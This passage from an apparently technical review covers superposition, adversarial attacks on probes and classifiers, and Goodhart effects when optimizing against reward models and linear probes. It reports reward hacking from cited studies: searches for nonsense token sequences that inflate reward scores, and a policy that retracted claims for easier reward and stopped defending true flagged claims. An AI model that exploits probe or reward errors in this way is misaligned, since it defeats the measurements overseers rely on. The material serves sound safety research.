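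This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula holds for any network of this linear form, with or without superposition, and a gradient attack on such a network is unlikely to find anything very different. Shi and colleagues likewise caution that the formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

In the control experiments, when the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack at any size tested. With the hidden layer fixed at two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. With five dimensions, it fell from 92.0% for five classes to 33.5% for twenty. When the researchers forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change that class's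 inputs.

Shi and colleagues point out that the experiment with perpendicular directions gives the network enough dimensions for every class. It therefore tests the mechanism but doesn't show how to remove interference from a network with more features than dimensions.

Stevinson and colleagues also asked why an attack made for one network often works on another. They proved that rotating all of a network's directions together leaves the best attack unchanged, because rotation preserves their dot products. Two networks that arrange their features in the same way should therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks.

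The training data largely determined whether the arrangements matched. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs tended to be active in pairs, 33% transferred. When a circular pattern of correlations linked all the classes, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred.

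Checking a probe on one network against a probe on another may therefore fail if the networks learned from similar data, because an input that exploits the overlaps in one may also fool the probe on the other. The study attacked class scores, however, and did not test pairs of probes.

### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them with the kind of layers that language models use. They trained these networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and inserted a narrow linear layer just before the classification head, which computes the class scores. Narrowing the inserted layer from ten dimensions to two forces the class directions to overlap more. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

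Nobody knows all the features in such a network, so the researchers compared two lists of numbers for each successful attack. For an attack that makes the network mistake a truck for a car, the first list records how much the pixel changes raise or lower the score of each of the other eight classes. The second records how much each of those classes overlaps with the difference between the car and truck directions. If interference shapes the attack, the lists should correlate. In this example, the attack lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps.

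| Bottleneck dimensions | Mean overlap between classes | Correlation of the two lists | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell as the bottleneck widened in two other architectures and in tests with 100 classes, where it dropped from 0.61 to 0.34. However, part of the correlation follows from the setup. Both lists depend on the same class directions, and in a two-dimensional bottleneck a successful attack has to move h roughly from the source class toward the target, which limits how much the lists can differ.

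The researchers use the last three columns of the table to reject a simpler explanation, that narrow networks are worse at everything. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rises and falls with accuracy on clean ones, but accuracy under attack stays low throughout. The same figures are also evidence against the classification head being the main source of vulnerability. Widening the bottleneck cut the mean overlap from 0.61 to 0.12 but barely changed accuracy under attack. As a share of accuracy on clean images, accuracy under attack fell from about 20% to 15%.

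Removing the overlaps stopped the attacks in the toy task. In the vision transformers, reducing the overlaps changed which other classes the attacks affected but not how often the attacks worked. Attacks on the wider networks must have exploited something else, which could be interference in earlier layers or a weakness unrelated to superposition.

The tests without a bottleneck used weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights. Strong weight decay leads a network to use fewer of its dimensions. As the researchers increased the penalty, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, out of 384, and the correlation between the two lists rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference can therefore also shape attacks on an unmodified architecture, but the correlation doesn't show that the attacks became easier.

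These patterns may also be less predictable in stronger networks. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes similarly in each run, for example with cats near dogs. A network first trained on millions of other images reached nearly 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its class directions were about equally spaced, and their order varied between runs.

Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet18, a widely used image classifier. They could not change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they could only study how robustness affects superposition, not the reverse. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activations of each of several ResNet18 versions that other researchers had adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton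 and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since densely packed features should be harder to separate.

They could think of no other change that would lower the rebuilding error, but Shi and colleagues object that nobody has tested for one. For instance, a network that ignores fine texture might have simpler activations, which would be easier to rebuild even if its feature directions overlap just as much.

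Gorton and Lewis also counted how many autoencoder features were active on 100,000 images. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack with many gradient steps raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by activating many overlapping features. But a one-step attack raised it only to 128. An autoencoder fitted to ordinary images might also activate more features on any unfamiliar input, which could explain the larger increase. A comparison with random noise of the same strength would help distinguish these explanations.

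None of these experiments tests the kind of feature a designer would most likely want as a goal. A classification head has one labelled direction per class, and the network was trained to separate exactly those classes. A feature like "this claim is false" is somewhere in a middle layer, among many others that nobody has listed. Stevinson and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study intermediate layers, but they describe this work as preliminary. The readout equation also applies to those layers if the features are linear, but it is still unknown how much interference an optimizer could produce there.

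### Other explanations of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that it fools a classifier but wouldn't fool a person. The toy experiments show that superposition is enough to make such examples possible, but not that it is necessary, and there is a simple reason to think it isn't.

Many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in a classifier's output even when the classifier stores no features in superposition. For example, a classifier with no hidden layer might multiply each of the 3,072 colour values in a small image by a weight of either 1/√3072 or −1/√3072 and add up the results. Moving each colour value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. A random change of the same size typically moves it by only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this linear explanation in 2015.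 Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but argue that the arrangement of features determines which directions are sensitive.

Ilyas and colleagues offered another explanation in 2019. They altered images so that a classifier misclassified them, labelled each image with the wrong class the classifier had chosen, and trained a new network on them. The new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class in ordinary images, even though people don't notice them. On this view, an attack exploits a correlated property rather than interference.

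Gorton and Lewis reply that an attack activates combinations of useful features that interfere with each other, and that a new network could learn those features from the altered images. The experiment doesn't show which account is right, and both could be partly right.

Other researchers attribute vulnerability to the shape of the boundaries between classes, to the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, or to networks using too few dimensions. The last explanation is close to superposition, but the three-class example shows that it is incomplete, because both versions of that network have the same number of classes and dimensions, and only one lets an attacker exploit class 3.

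The evidence doesn't establish that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples, a possibility Gorton and Lewis take seriously. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change, so superposition may matter most where a network is short of capacity and be secondary elsewhere. This explanation fits the vision-transformer results better. If they're right, eliminating interference wouldn't make a reading safe to optimize, because an optimizer would then exploit whichever remaining weakness required the smallest change.

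### Adversarial training and its cost

If overlaps make a probe's reading easy to exploit, one remedy is to adversarially train the network that the probe reads. Elhage and colleagues briefly tried this on their toy networks. It reduced superposition, but eliminating superposition required attacks with 80% of the input's length, which they considered unreasonably large.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features a toy network drops under adversarial training. The set-up again had 100 features and 20 dimensions, but 70 of the features were weak, with values 30 times smaller than those of the other 30. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels tested. With ordinary training, the network kept all 100 at the two sparsest levels. When all the features were equally strong, adversarial training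 still made the network drop more of them than ordinary training did.

The clean split between weak and strong features depends partly on the settings. Each attack was a tenth as long as an average input, and strong features account for most of an input's length. At the sparsest level, the attack was about five times as large as a weak feature's full value, so the network could hardly have protected the weak features. Elimadi also chose the sparsity levels from the range where the effect appears consistently. The experiment shows clearly how robustness can use up capacity, but it doesn't measure how much capacity a real network would lose.

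Adversarial training may not always reduce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured it in trained image classifiers with an "effective" number of features. They fit a sparse autoencoder to a layer, calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and compute

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F equals n when n features have equal shares, and is close to 1 when one feature accounts for nearly all the activation. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the paper's measure of superposition.

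Adversarial training increased F by up to a factor of two in tasks with two classes and reduced it by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Single-layer networks with 8 units lost features in every task, while those with 512 units gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that help defend them, and that networks without it have to drop some.

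They present this as contradicting the idea that superposition causes vulnerability, but the contradiction may be smaller than it appears. The robust ResNet18 models that Gorton and Lewis studied classify images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and one would expect a loss of features on a task that demanding. An increase in F also doesn't necessarily mean more harmful interference, since a network can add features whose directions barely overlap with existing ones. Shi and colleagues add that F depends on the fitted autoencoder and may reflect its errors.

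Adversarial training is also limited by the size of the attacks it uses, which matters if the network's features will define a goal. It usually protects against small changes to real inputs, but an optimizer maximizing a reading isn't restricted to inputs near real ones. Stevinson and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training also protects mainly against the type of attack used in training. But they cite several studies in which the gradients of adversarially trained image networks pointed in directions that were meaningful to people. Gradient ascent on such a network might be more likely to produce a picture of the intended object.

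The loss of capacity could do the most harm to goals that depend on subtle properties. If "this claim is false" is a weak feature in the network, adversarial training may remove it along with the interference, leaving the designer without a feature to optimize.

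## How selection and search inflate an imperfect reading

Attacks on toy networks and image classifiers use gradients to find a reading's weak points. An engineer who keeps whichever of 32 answers a probe scores highest can't search this way, because the model has already written the answers. The same probe can therefore guide one optimizer well and another poorly.

### Picking the best of n answers

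The reading is R = V + E, where V is the value of the target property and E is the error. Best-of-n keeps the answer with the highest R. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances 1 and σ², respectively.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, in this case, answers with reading r have an average target value of r/(1 + σ²). Because the program chooses by the reading alone, the expected gain in target value is 1/(1 + σ²) times the expected gain in the reading.

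With σ = 0.5, the share is 80%. The largest of 32 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.07, and R has a standard deviation of √1.25 ≈ 1.118, so the winning reading averages about 2.31. Of that, about 1.85 is the winner's target value and 0.46 is error. Choosing by V directly would give an average target value of about 2.07. With n = 1,000, the winning reading averages 3.62 and its target value 2.90, so the gap widens but the target value still rises. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this gap to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

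The share depends on how much the target varies among the candidates. If all 32 answers are about equally true and V has a standard deviation of 0.1, the share falls to about 4%. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error that is the same for every answer does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

### When the optimizer can look for the error

In best-of-n, large errors appear only as often as the model happens to produce them. With σ = 0.5, an error of 1 is as rare as a target value of 2. Most high readings are therefore due to a high target value.

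Gradient ascent is limited by how much it can change the input, and it can reach a rare input as easily as a common one that requires the same size of change. Suppose that this size is measured by Euclidean distance, and that a given amount of change can move the error s times as far as it can move the target. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the target then accounts for 1/(1 + s²) of the largest increase in the reading that the optimizer can achieve. This is the best-of-n formula with σ, how much the error ordinarily varies, replaced by s, how easily the optimizer can move it. The target's share is 50% if both are equally easy to move and 10% if the error is three times as easy to move.

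The same overlaps between features do almost no harm under selection but severe harm under unrestricted search. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, 100 active features with random overlaps produce interference of about 0.16. If the target has a standard deviation of 1, best-of-n selection keeps about 98% of its gain. With 16 features per dimension, the target accounts for only 1/16 of the reading under the best exploit within a Euclidean budget, which corresponds to s = √15.

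Reinforcement learning falls between these cases. It samples answers as best-of-n does, but then makes the high-scoring ones more likely and samples again. An error that was rare at the start can become common if the policy produces it often enough to be rewarded.

### Noise, correlated properties and errors that search can find

Random noise varies from answer to answer independently of the target. It makes the winner's reading too high, as in the best-of-n calculation, but the target still improves on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people optimize for it. A designer who knows σ can correct the estimate by multiplying each reading by 1/(1 + σ²).

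A correlated property tracks the target on ordinary data but stops tracking it under optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that learns to prefer long answers because the longer answers in its training data were better. Beyond some length, the extra words don't help. Length may also never have caused the quality. If informative answers just tend to be long, padding an answer doesn't improve it even at moderate lengths. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case from Wahi (2026) in which a prompt change raised a model's score for matching reference rationales from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had copied the wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

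Other errors occur on inputs so rare that they barely affect accuracy on ordinary data, but a search can find them. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two of them each make up 49% of samples. One has a true value of 0.9 and a reading of 0.62, and the other has a true value of 0.6 and a reading of 0.48. The third makes up the remaining 2% and has the lowest true value, 0.4, but the highest reading, 0.64. The best-of-n figures below are calculated from these numbers.

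| Answers sampled | Chance of picking the rare output | Average reading | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 32 | 48% | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Choosing among a few samples helps because the reading ranks the two common outputs correctly. With 32 samples, the result is already worse than a single random answer. A directed search would find the rare output directly.

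Interference can behave in all three ways. It acts like random noise when a program selects among ordinary answers and the overlaps have mixed signs. It acts like a correlated property when training has placed related features, such as "December" and "Christmas", close together. It becomes an error that search can find when an optimizer can combine features that rarely occur together. The layer's geometry may be the same in each case, so the overlaps alone don't determine how much damage they will do.

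### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the target score changes as optimization against a proxy gets stronger. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used its scores to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. They then optimized against each proxy by best-of-n or reinforcement learning and tracked the gold score.

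A reward model is a language model with an added output that returns a single number, usually by a linear readout of the last activation vector. It closely resembles a probe, except that its designer trains the network as well as the readout.

To measure the amount of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the original policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), summed over all outputs y

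It is zero if the policies are identical and grows as π favours outputs that π₀ rarely produced. For best-of-n they used ln n − (n − 1)/n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) describes as an upper bound. At n = 32, it is about 2.5. With d = √KL, two formulas fitted the gold score G:

best-of-n: G = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: G = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. According to the formulas, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-n formula came from data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

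Normally distributed, independent noise can't explain the decline, because with such noise the target would rise steadily with the reading. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to noise and most of β to proxies failing on answers unlike their training data. Larger proxies had smaller β, but a larger policy over-optimized about as much as a smaller one. These results measure only the proxy's departure from the gold model, not any mistakes the gold model makes about what people want.

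*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. But a quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain.

Khalaf and colleagues proved that the true reward in best-of-n can follow only four patterns as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models using best-of-n with up to 405 answers. The model that gave its chosen answers the highest normalized scores chose answers with the lowest gold scores, so a high reading is a poor basis for choosing between proxies.

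Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the attainable gain depends on the number of labels. In their model, rewards are independent normal draws and the optimizer learns about them from M pairwise comparisons. The largest possible gain is then roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K)

where K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds about ln M, the labels can't support any further gain. More labels help slowly: increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

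Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and best-of-n sampling, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and ln M explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes between them, though it clearly distinguishes both from growth proportional to M or √M. They did not train a policy, and their bound sets an upper limit on the gain but does not predict when the target falls.

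### KL penalties and heavy tails

During training, developers often reduce the reward by a multiple of the KL divergence, to keep the policy close to outputs on which the reward is reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that the result may depend on the training settings. Researchers have since measured the effect of KL penalties with lie-detector probes.

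*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that the KL penalty can fail completely if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx). A policy can then get an arbitrarily high average reading while incurring almost no penalty, by producing an extreme output very rarely.

Suppose the chance of a reading above x is 1/x³, for x of at least 1. A reading above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion outputs. Raising its frequency to once in a thousand increases the average reading by about 1.5, but the KL divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.013 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Getting the same increase from rarer and more extreme outputs requires even less divergence. If the reading instead has a standard normal distribution, raising the average by 1.5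 requires a divergence of at least 1.125 nats. Shifting the whole distribution achieves this minimum.

If the target V is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence can't have changed its average V by much. So the reading can grow without limit while average V barely changes, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem doesn't assume that V and E are independent. It shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them.

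They also proved that if V and E are independent and light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and R has a continuous distribution, then weakening the KL penalty makes the average target value of the optimal policy grow without limit. This can fail if V and E are dependent. In their counterexample, V is standard normal, and E has mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, but is exactly zero otherwise. The reading is unbiased at every value of V, yet almost all extreme readings come from answers with an ordinary V, because a large error is more likely than an equally large V. Stronger selection therefore eventually stops raising the average target value. The paper gives the limit of this average as 0, but the calculation gives 1.

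If the error has a heavier tail, more optimization can reduce the target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the target's, the target and the reading are negatively correlated among the highest readings.

The KL penalty is weak here because it averages over the policy's outputs, so a huge increase in the frequency of one rare output counts for little. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose Rényi divergences instead. The one of order 2 is

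D₂ = ln Σ π(y)²/π₀(y)

Because D₂ squares π(y), it heavily penalizes large increases in probability. In the example with the once-in-a-billion reading, the change with a KL divergence of 0.013 nats has a D₂ of about 6.9.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rewards that they raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power to make them heavy-tailed. The score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties. The penalty weight was the same throughout, and these Rényi divergences are never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

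In a second experiment, a policy learned to search for token sequences that a reward model scores highly, even if the text is nonsense. The rewards were not altered this time, but under the KL penalty they still developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's scores eventually fell. The tail of a reward on ordinary text is therefore an unreliable guide to its tail after a directed search.

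### Is interference light-tailed?

A probe that reads activation vectors rescaled to a fixed length has a maximum reading, so its readings can't be strictly heavy-tailed, and optimization can't produce arbitrarily high readings at arbitrarily small KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues make the same point about any model with a finite context window, since it has only finitely many possible inputs. They list bounded rewards as a way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. But they also count a bounded distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

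That range can be wide. Suppose the rescaled vector has 4,096 entries and length 64, and w has length 1. If activation vectors pointed in random directions, the readings would have a standard deviation of about 1 and a maximum possible value of 64, so a rare input could produce a reading dozens of standard deviations above the mean.

In theory, interference should have light tails below the maximum because it is a sum of many small terms. For a fixed number of active features with random directions, Vompa's guarantee implies that large errors are about as rare as in a normal distribution. Real inputs fit these assumptions less well. The number of active features varies between inputs, which makes extreme sums more common than under a normal distribution of the same variance. A few features may also be much more active than the rest, and the overlaps between trained feature directions depend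 on the data.

These claims rest on argument, since nobody appears to have measured the tail of interference itself. The nearest measurements are Kwa and colleagues' tests of two reward models. The larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normal scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's scores were roughly normal, but the distribution of Starling's was ambiguous.

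Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. If the reward were normally distributed, the same KL divergence could raise the average by five standard deviations. These tests measured the whole reward rather than its error, and a stronger search might have found sequences that inflate the reward more.

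Light tails would not make interference safe. Gao and colleagues saw the gold score decline, even though Kwa and colleagues found light tails in other reward models. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the error depends on the target, because a policy optimized for high error may activate features in the reward model that people consider undesirable. They suggest building reward models whose errors are perpendicular to human preferences. A linear probe can't avoid every overlap, so a designer would have to choose which features to protect against.

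### Limiting the optimization

If the target rises before it falls, a designer can stop optimizing near the peak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of this idea, called Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about the true reward, however small, some proxy carrying that much information improves on the uninformed baseline if the optimizer is weak enough. The proof shows only that such a proxy exists, so it doesn't help a designer decide how far to optimize the reading of a probe they already have.

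Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as before, while reinforcement learning has no such limit. With n = 32, for example, a once-in-a-billion output stays below one in 30 million.

Khalaf and colleagues choose the strength of optimization by checking a sample of answers against the true reward. One of their methods softens best-of-n by picking randomly among the n answers, with higher probability for answers that have a higher proxy reading. In one test, with 60,000 answers to a single prompt, they reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring answers. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, softened selection with a tuned setting beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from around n = 50. If higher proxy readings always meant lower true reward, the best setting was not to optimize.

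The right amount of optimization differs between methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL budget calibrated on best-of-n would be wrong for reinforcement learning.

Heavy-tailed error is also a problem when a system accepts any output above a high threshold instead of seeking the highest reading. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the target, the average target value of the accepted outputs approaches the average for all outputs as the threshold rises.

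A designer can also collect new labels as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues estimate that training a new proxy at each of k equally spaced stages increases the final gold score by βd ln k. They assume, without testing, that α and β stay the same at each stage and that the distances add up. Refitting a probe on the policy's latest answers would be the equivalent for a reading. It could correct errors on the kinds of answers the policy has started to produce, but the new probe would still overlap with features that those answers don't contain.

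## Reinforcement learning with probe scores as the reward

Experiments that optimize a probe's score differ mainly in how hard they optimize it. One picks the highest-scoring of 32 finished answers, and another trains a policy for 100 steps with the score as its only reward.

### A penalty on sycophancy

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Developers often train language models against a reward model fitted to people's preferences, and because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model can favour sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, tried to correct this with a linear probe that reads the reward model's activations while it scores an answer. They replaced the reward R with

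R − λS

where S is the probe's sycophancy reading and λ is the weight of the penalty.

They trained the probe on about 400 examples. In the first set, the sycophantic answer always agreed with the user, so a probe trained on that set alone would penalize any agreement, even with a true claim such as that the Earth is round. They therefore added questions with known answers and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user was wrong. The final probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

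To test the penalty, the researchers had a language model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the comment with the highest score. The user either liked the poem, disliked it or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged how often the comments were more positive than those written when the user gave no opinion. For one sycophantic model, this happened for 70% of poems the user liked and 7% of those the user disliked, a gap of 63 percentage points. When the score was the original reward from a 13-billion-parameter reward model, the gap grew as the number of comments per poem increased, but adding the penalty made it shrink. A second reward model reduced the gap even without the penalty, but the penalty reduced it more.

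Papadatos and Freedman used mild optimization. They set λ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the reward among answers to the same prompt. If the penalty and reward were independent and normally distributed, the best of 32 answers would have a sycophancy reading only about 1.2 standard deviations below average.

The experiment did not measure how much of the fall in the probe's reading came from interference. A correlated property may also have contributed. In the training examples about poems, all the comments labelled non-sycophantic were neutral, so the probe may partly detect strong opinions of any kind. Selecting bland comments would also shrink the gap. The experiment did not test whether the comments remained useful.

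### The same penalty during training

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to train models, taking S from a probe, a difference of averages or a sparse autoencoder feature. They trained the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The pairs are fixed in advance, so the policy can't generate new text during training and learn from the probe's scores on it.

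They explain the effect of the penalty with a standard result. If training maximizes a reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy π₀, the best policy is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Subtracting λS from the reward multiplies each output's probability by exp(−λS(y)/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Any error in S has the same exponential effect. If λ/β is 2 and an output's reading is too high by 1.5, its probability relative to an output with no error falls by a factor of e³, or about 20.

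In one experiment, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on a public preference dataset and tried, one habit at a time, to stop it from learning certain formatting habits. The habits were bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes, which a program can count exactly. Penalizing probe scores was one of the two most effective methods for reducing formatting overall, but it often reduced other habits as well as the intended one. A linear probe for one habit acted more like a probe for elaborate formatting in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more specific but reduced formatting less, perhaps because separate features represented bold text in different contexts.

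A probe for bold text could respond to tables because the two occur together in its training examples, or because their directions overlap inside the network. Bhalla and colleagues measured the side effects in the model's output, but did not measure how much interference contributed to them.

Bhalla and colleagues also used the formula in reverse, to strengthen models' refusals of harmful requests, which the same dataset had weakened. This worked fairly consistently across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, usually without making them refuse more harmless requests. Sycophancy was harder to change. A larger λ only brought it back to roughly its level before DPO, and very large values lowered scores on general benchmarks. They attribute this to the dataset, which contained few clearly sycophantic responses outside one group of physics questions.

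### Training a model to correct its claims

Reinforcement learning lets the policy write new text and reinforces whatever scores well, so it puts more optimization pressure on a probe than DPO does. Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, used reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations, which are specific claims that a model makes up. They took Gemma's long answers to questions about subjects like medicine, law and biography. Gemini extracted about 5 million checkable claims from these answers and looked each one up on the web. The average answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them hallucinations.

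Four probes learned from Gemini's labels. The first locates claims in an answer, and the second estimates the probability that each is a hallucination. If this probability is at least 0.7, the policy receives the claim again in a separate context and decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it. It then writes a short passage to carry out the decision. The third probe scores corrections and the fourth scores retractions. During training, all four probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the policy's text.

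Each of the two reward probes learns which tokens to attend to, takes a weighted average of their activations, and applies a linear readout to the result. If the attention weights stay the same, the readout equation applies and overlapping features interfere as before. But the policy can also raise the score by shifting weight to different tokens, which a simple linear probe doesn't allow.

Prasad and colleagues describe the reward as the probe's score multiplied by ratings of legibility and relevance from the original Gemma. In practice, the ratings act mostly as filters. An illegible passage gets −0.2, and a vague one gets 0. A passage that passes the filters gets the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Because of the upper limit, raising the score above 0.95 doesn't increase the reward.

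Retractions had a lower maximum reward than corrections because they are easier. The policy only has to identify a doubtful claim to retract it, but must also produce the right answer to correct it. Only 15% of the original Gemma's corrections fixed the error, while 69% of its retractions were right. A further adjustment kept the policy close to a target of 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

The results during training show why this adjustment was necessary. After 60 steps, the policy properly retracted about half of the hallucinations that the monitoring probes had caught, up from 13% at the start, but the share it fixed had fallen from 4% to under 3%. Retracting was an easier way to earn reward than fixing. The adjustment then reduced the reward for retractions, and by step 360 the policy fixed about 17% and retracted about 36%.

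### Where the 58% comes from

The main result, a 58% fall in hallucinations, is for the whole system, in which the monitoring probes stay active after training and the policy's corrections and retractions go directly into its answers. The policy writes 32 versions of each correction or retraction, and the reward probes help choose between them. The figures below are averages over three training runs, calculated from the published results.

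| Stage | Hallucinations per answer | Fall, as a share of the original number |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained policy, answers left as written | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained policy, corrections and retractions placed in the text | 9.6 | 35% |
| After counting which claims they resolved | 7.4 | 13% |

The 10% fall is a side effect of rewarding the policy's corrections and retractions, which also led it to make fewer false claims in its original answers. The policy made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Gemini preferred the trained policy's answers 50.9% of the time, which is close to chance. Most benchmark scores barely changed, though one test of general knowledge fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

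The largest part of the fall, 35%, comes from what the policy writes after a correction. If it corrects a wrong date early in an answer, it may avoid basing later claims on that date, and it may become more careful in general. Answers with corrections in the text contained slightly fewer claims, about 59, but that is too small a drop to explain the fall. Much of this effect doesn't depend on training. In a blog post, Prasad and colleagues report that placing the original Gemma's own corrections in the text reduced later hallucinations by 24.9%.

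Only the last 13% measures whether a passage resolves the claim it addresses, which is what the reward probes scored. This figure already subtracts the true claims that the policy wrongly revised, about 0.9 per answer, from the roughly 3.1 hallucinations it resolved.

Comparing the trained policy with the original Gemma under the same monitoring shows how much the reward contributed. The original model, with its corrections placed in the text, achieves a reduction of about 31%. Training raises this to about 57%, and choosing the best of 32 attempts adds only one or two points. Training on the probe scores therefore accounts for nearly half of the total reduction, and the monitoring system accounts for most of the rest.

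Prasad and colleagues also trained Gemma directly on the examples used to fit the reward probes. With monitoring, this reduced hallucinations by 39% in a single run, well short of the reduction from reinforcement learning. In an earlier version of the project, they used ratings that Gemma stated in words as the reward, and the policy hallucinated more. They did not repeat that experiment with the final method, but it is some evidence that Gemma's activations provided a better signal than its stated ratings.

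### True claims that the policy stopped defending

The monitoring probes sometimes flagged true claims. The original Gemma maintained about 37% of these claims when flagged. After 96 steps of training, the policy maintained fewer than 1% of them, and by the end of training it maintained almost none.

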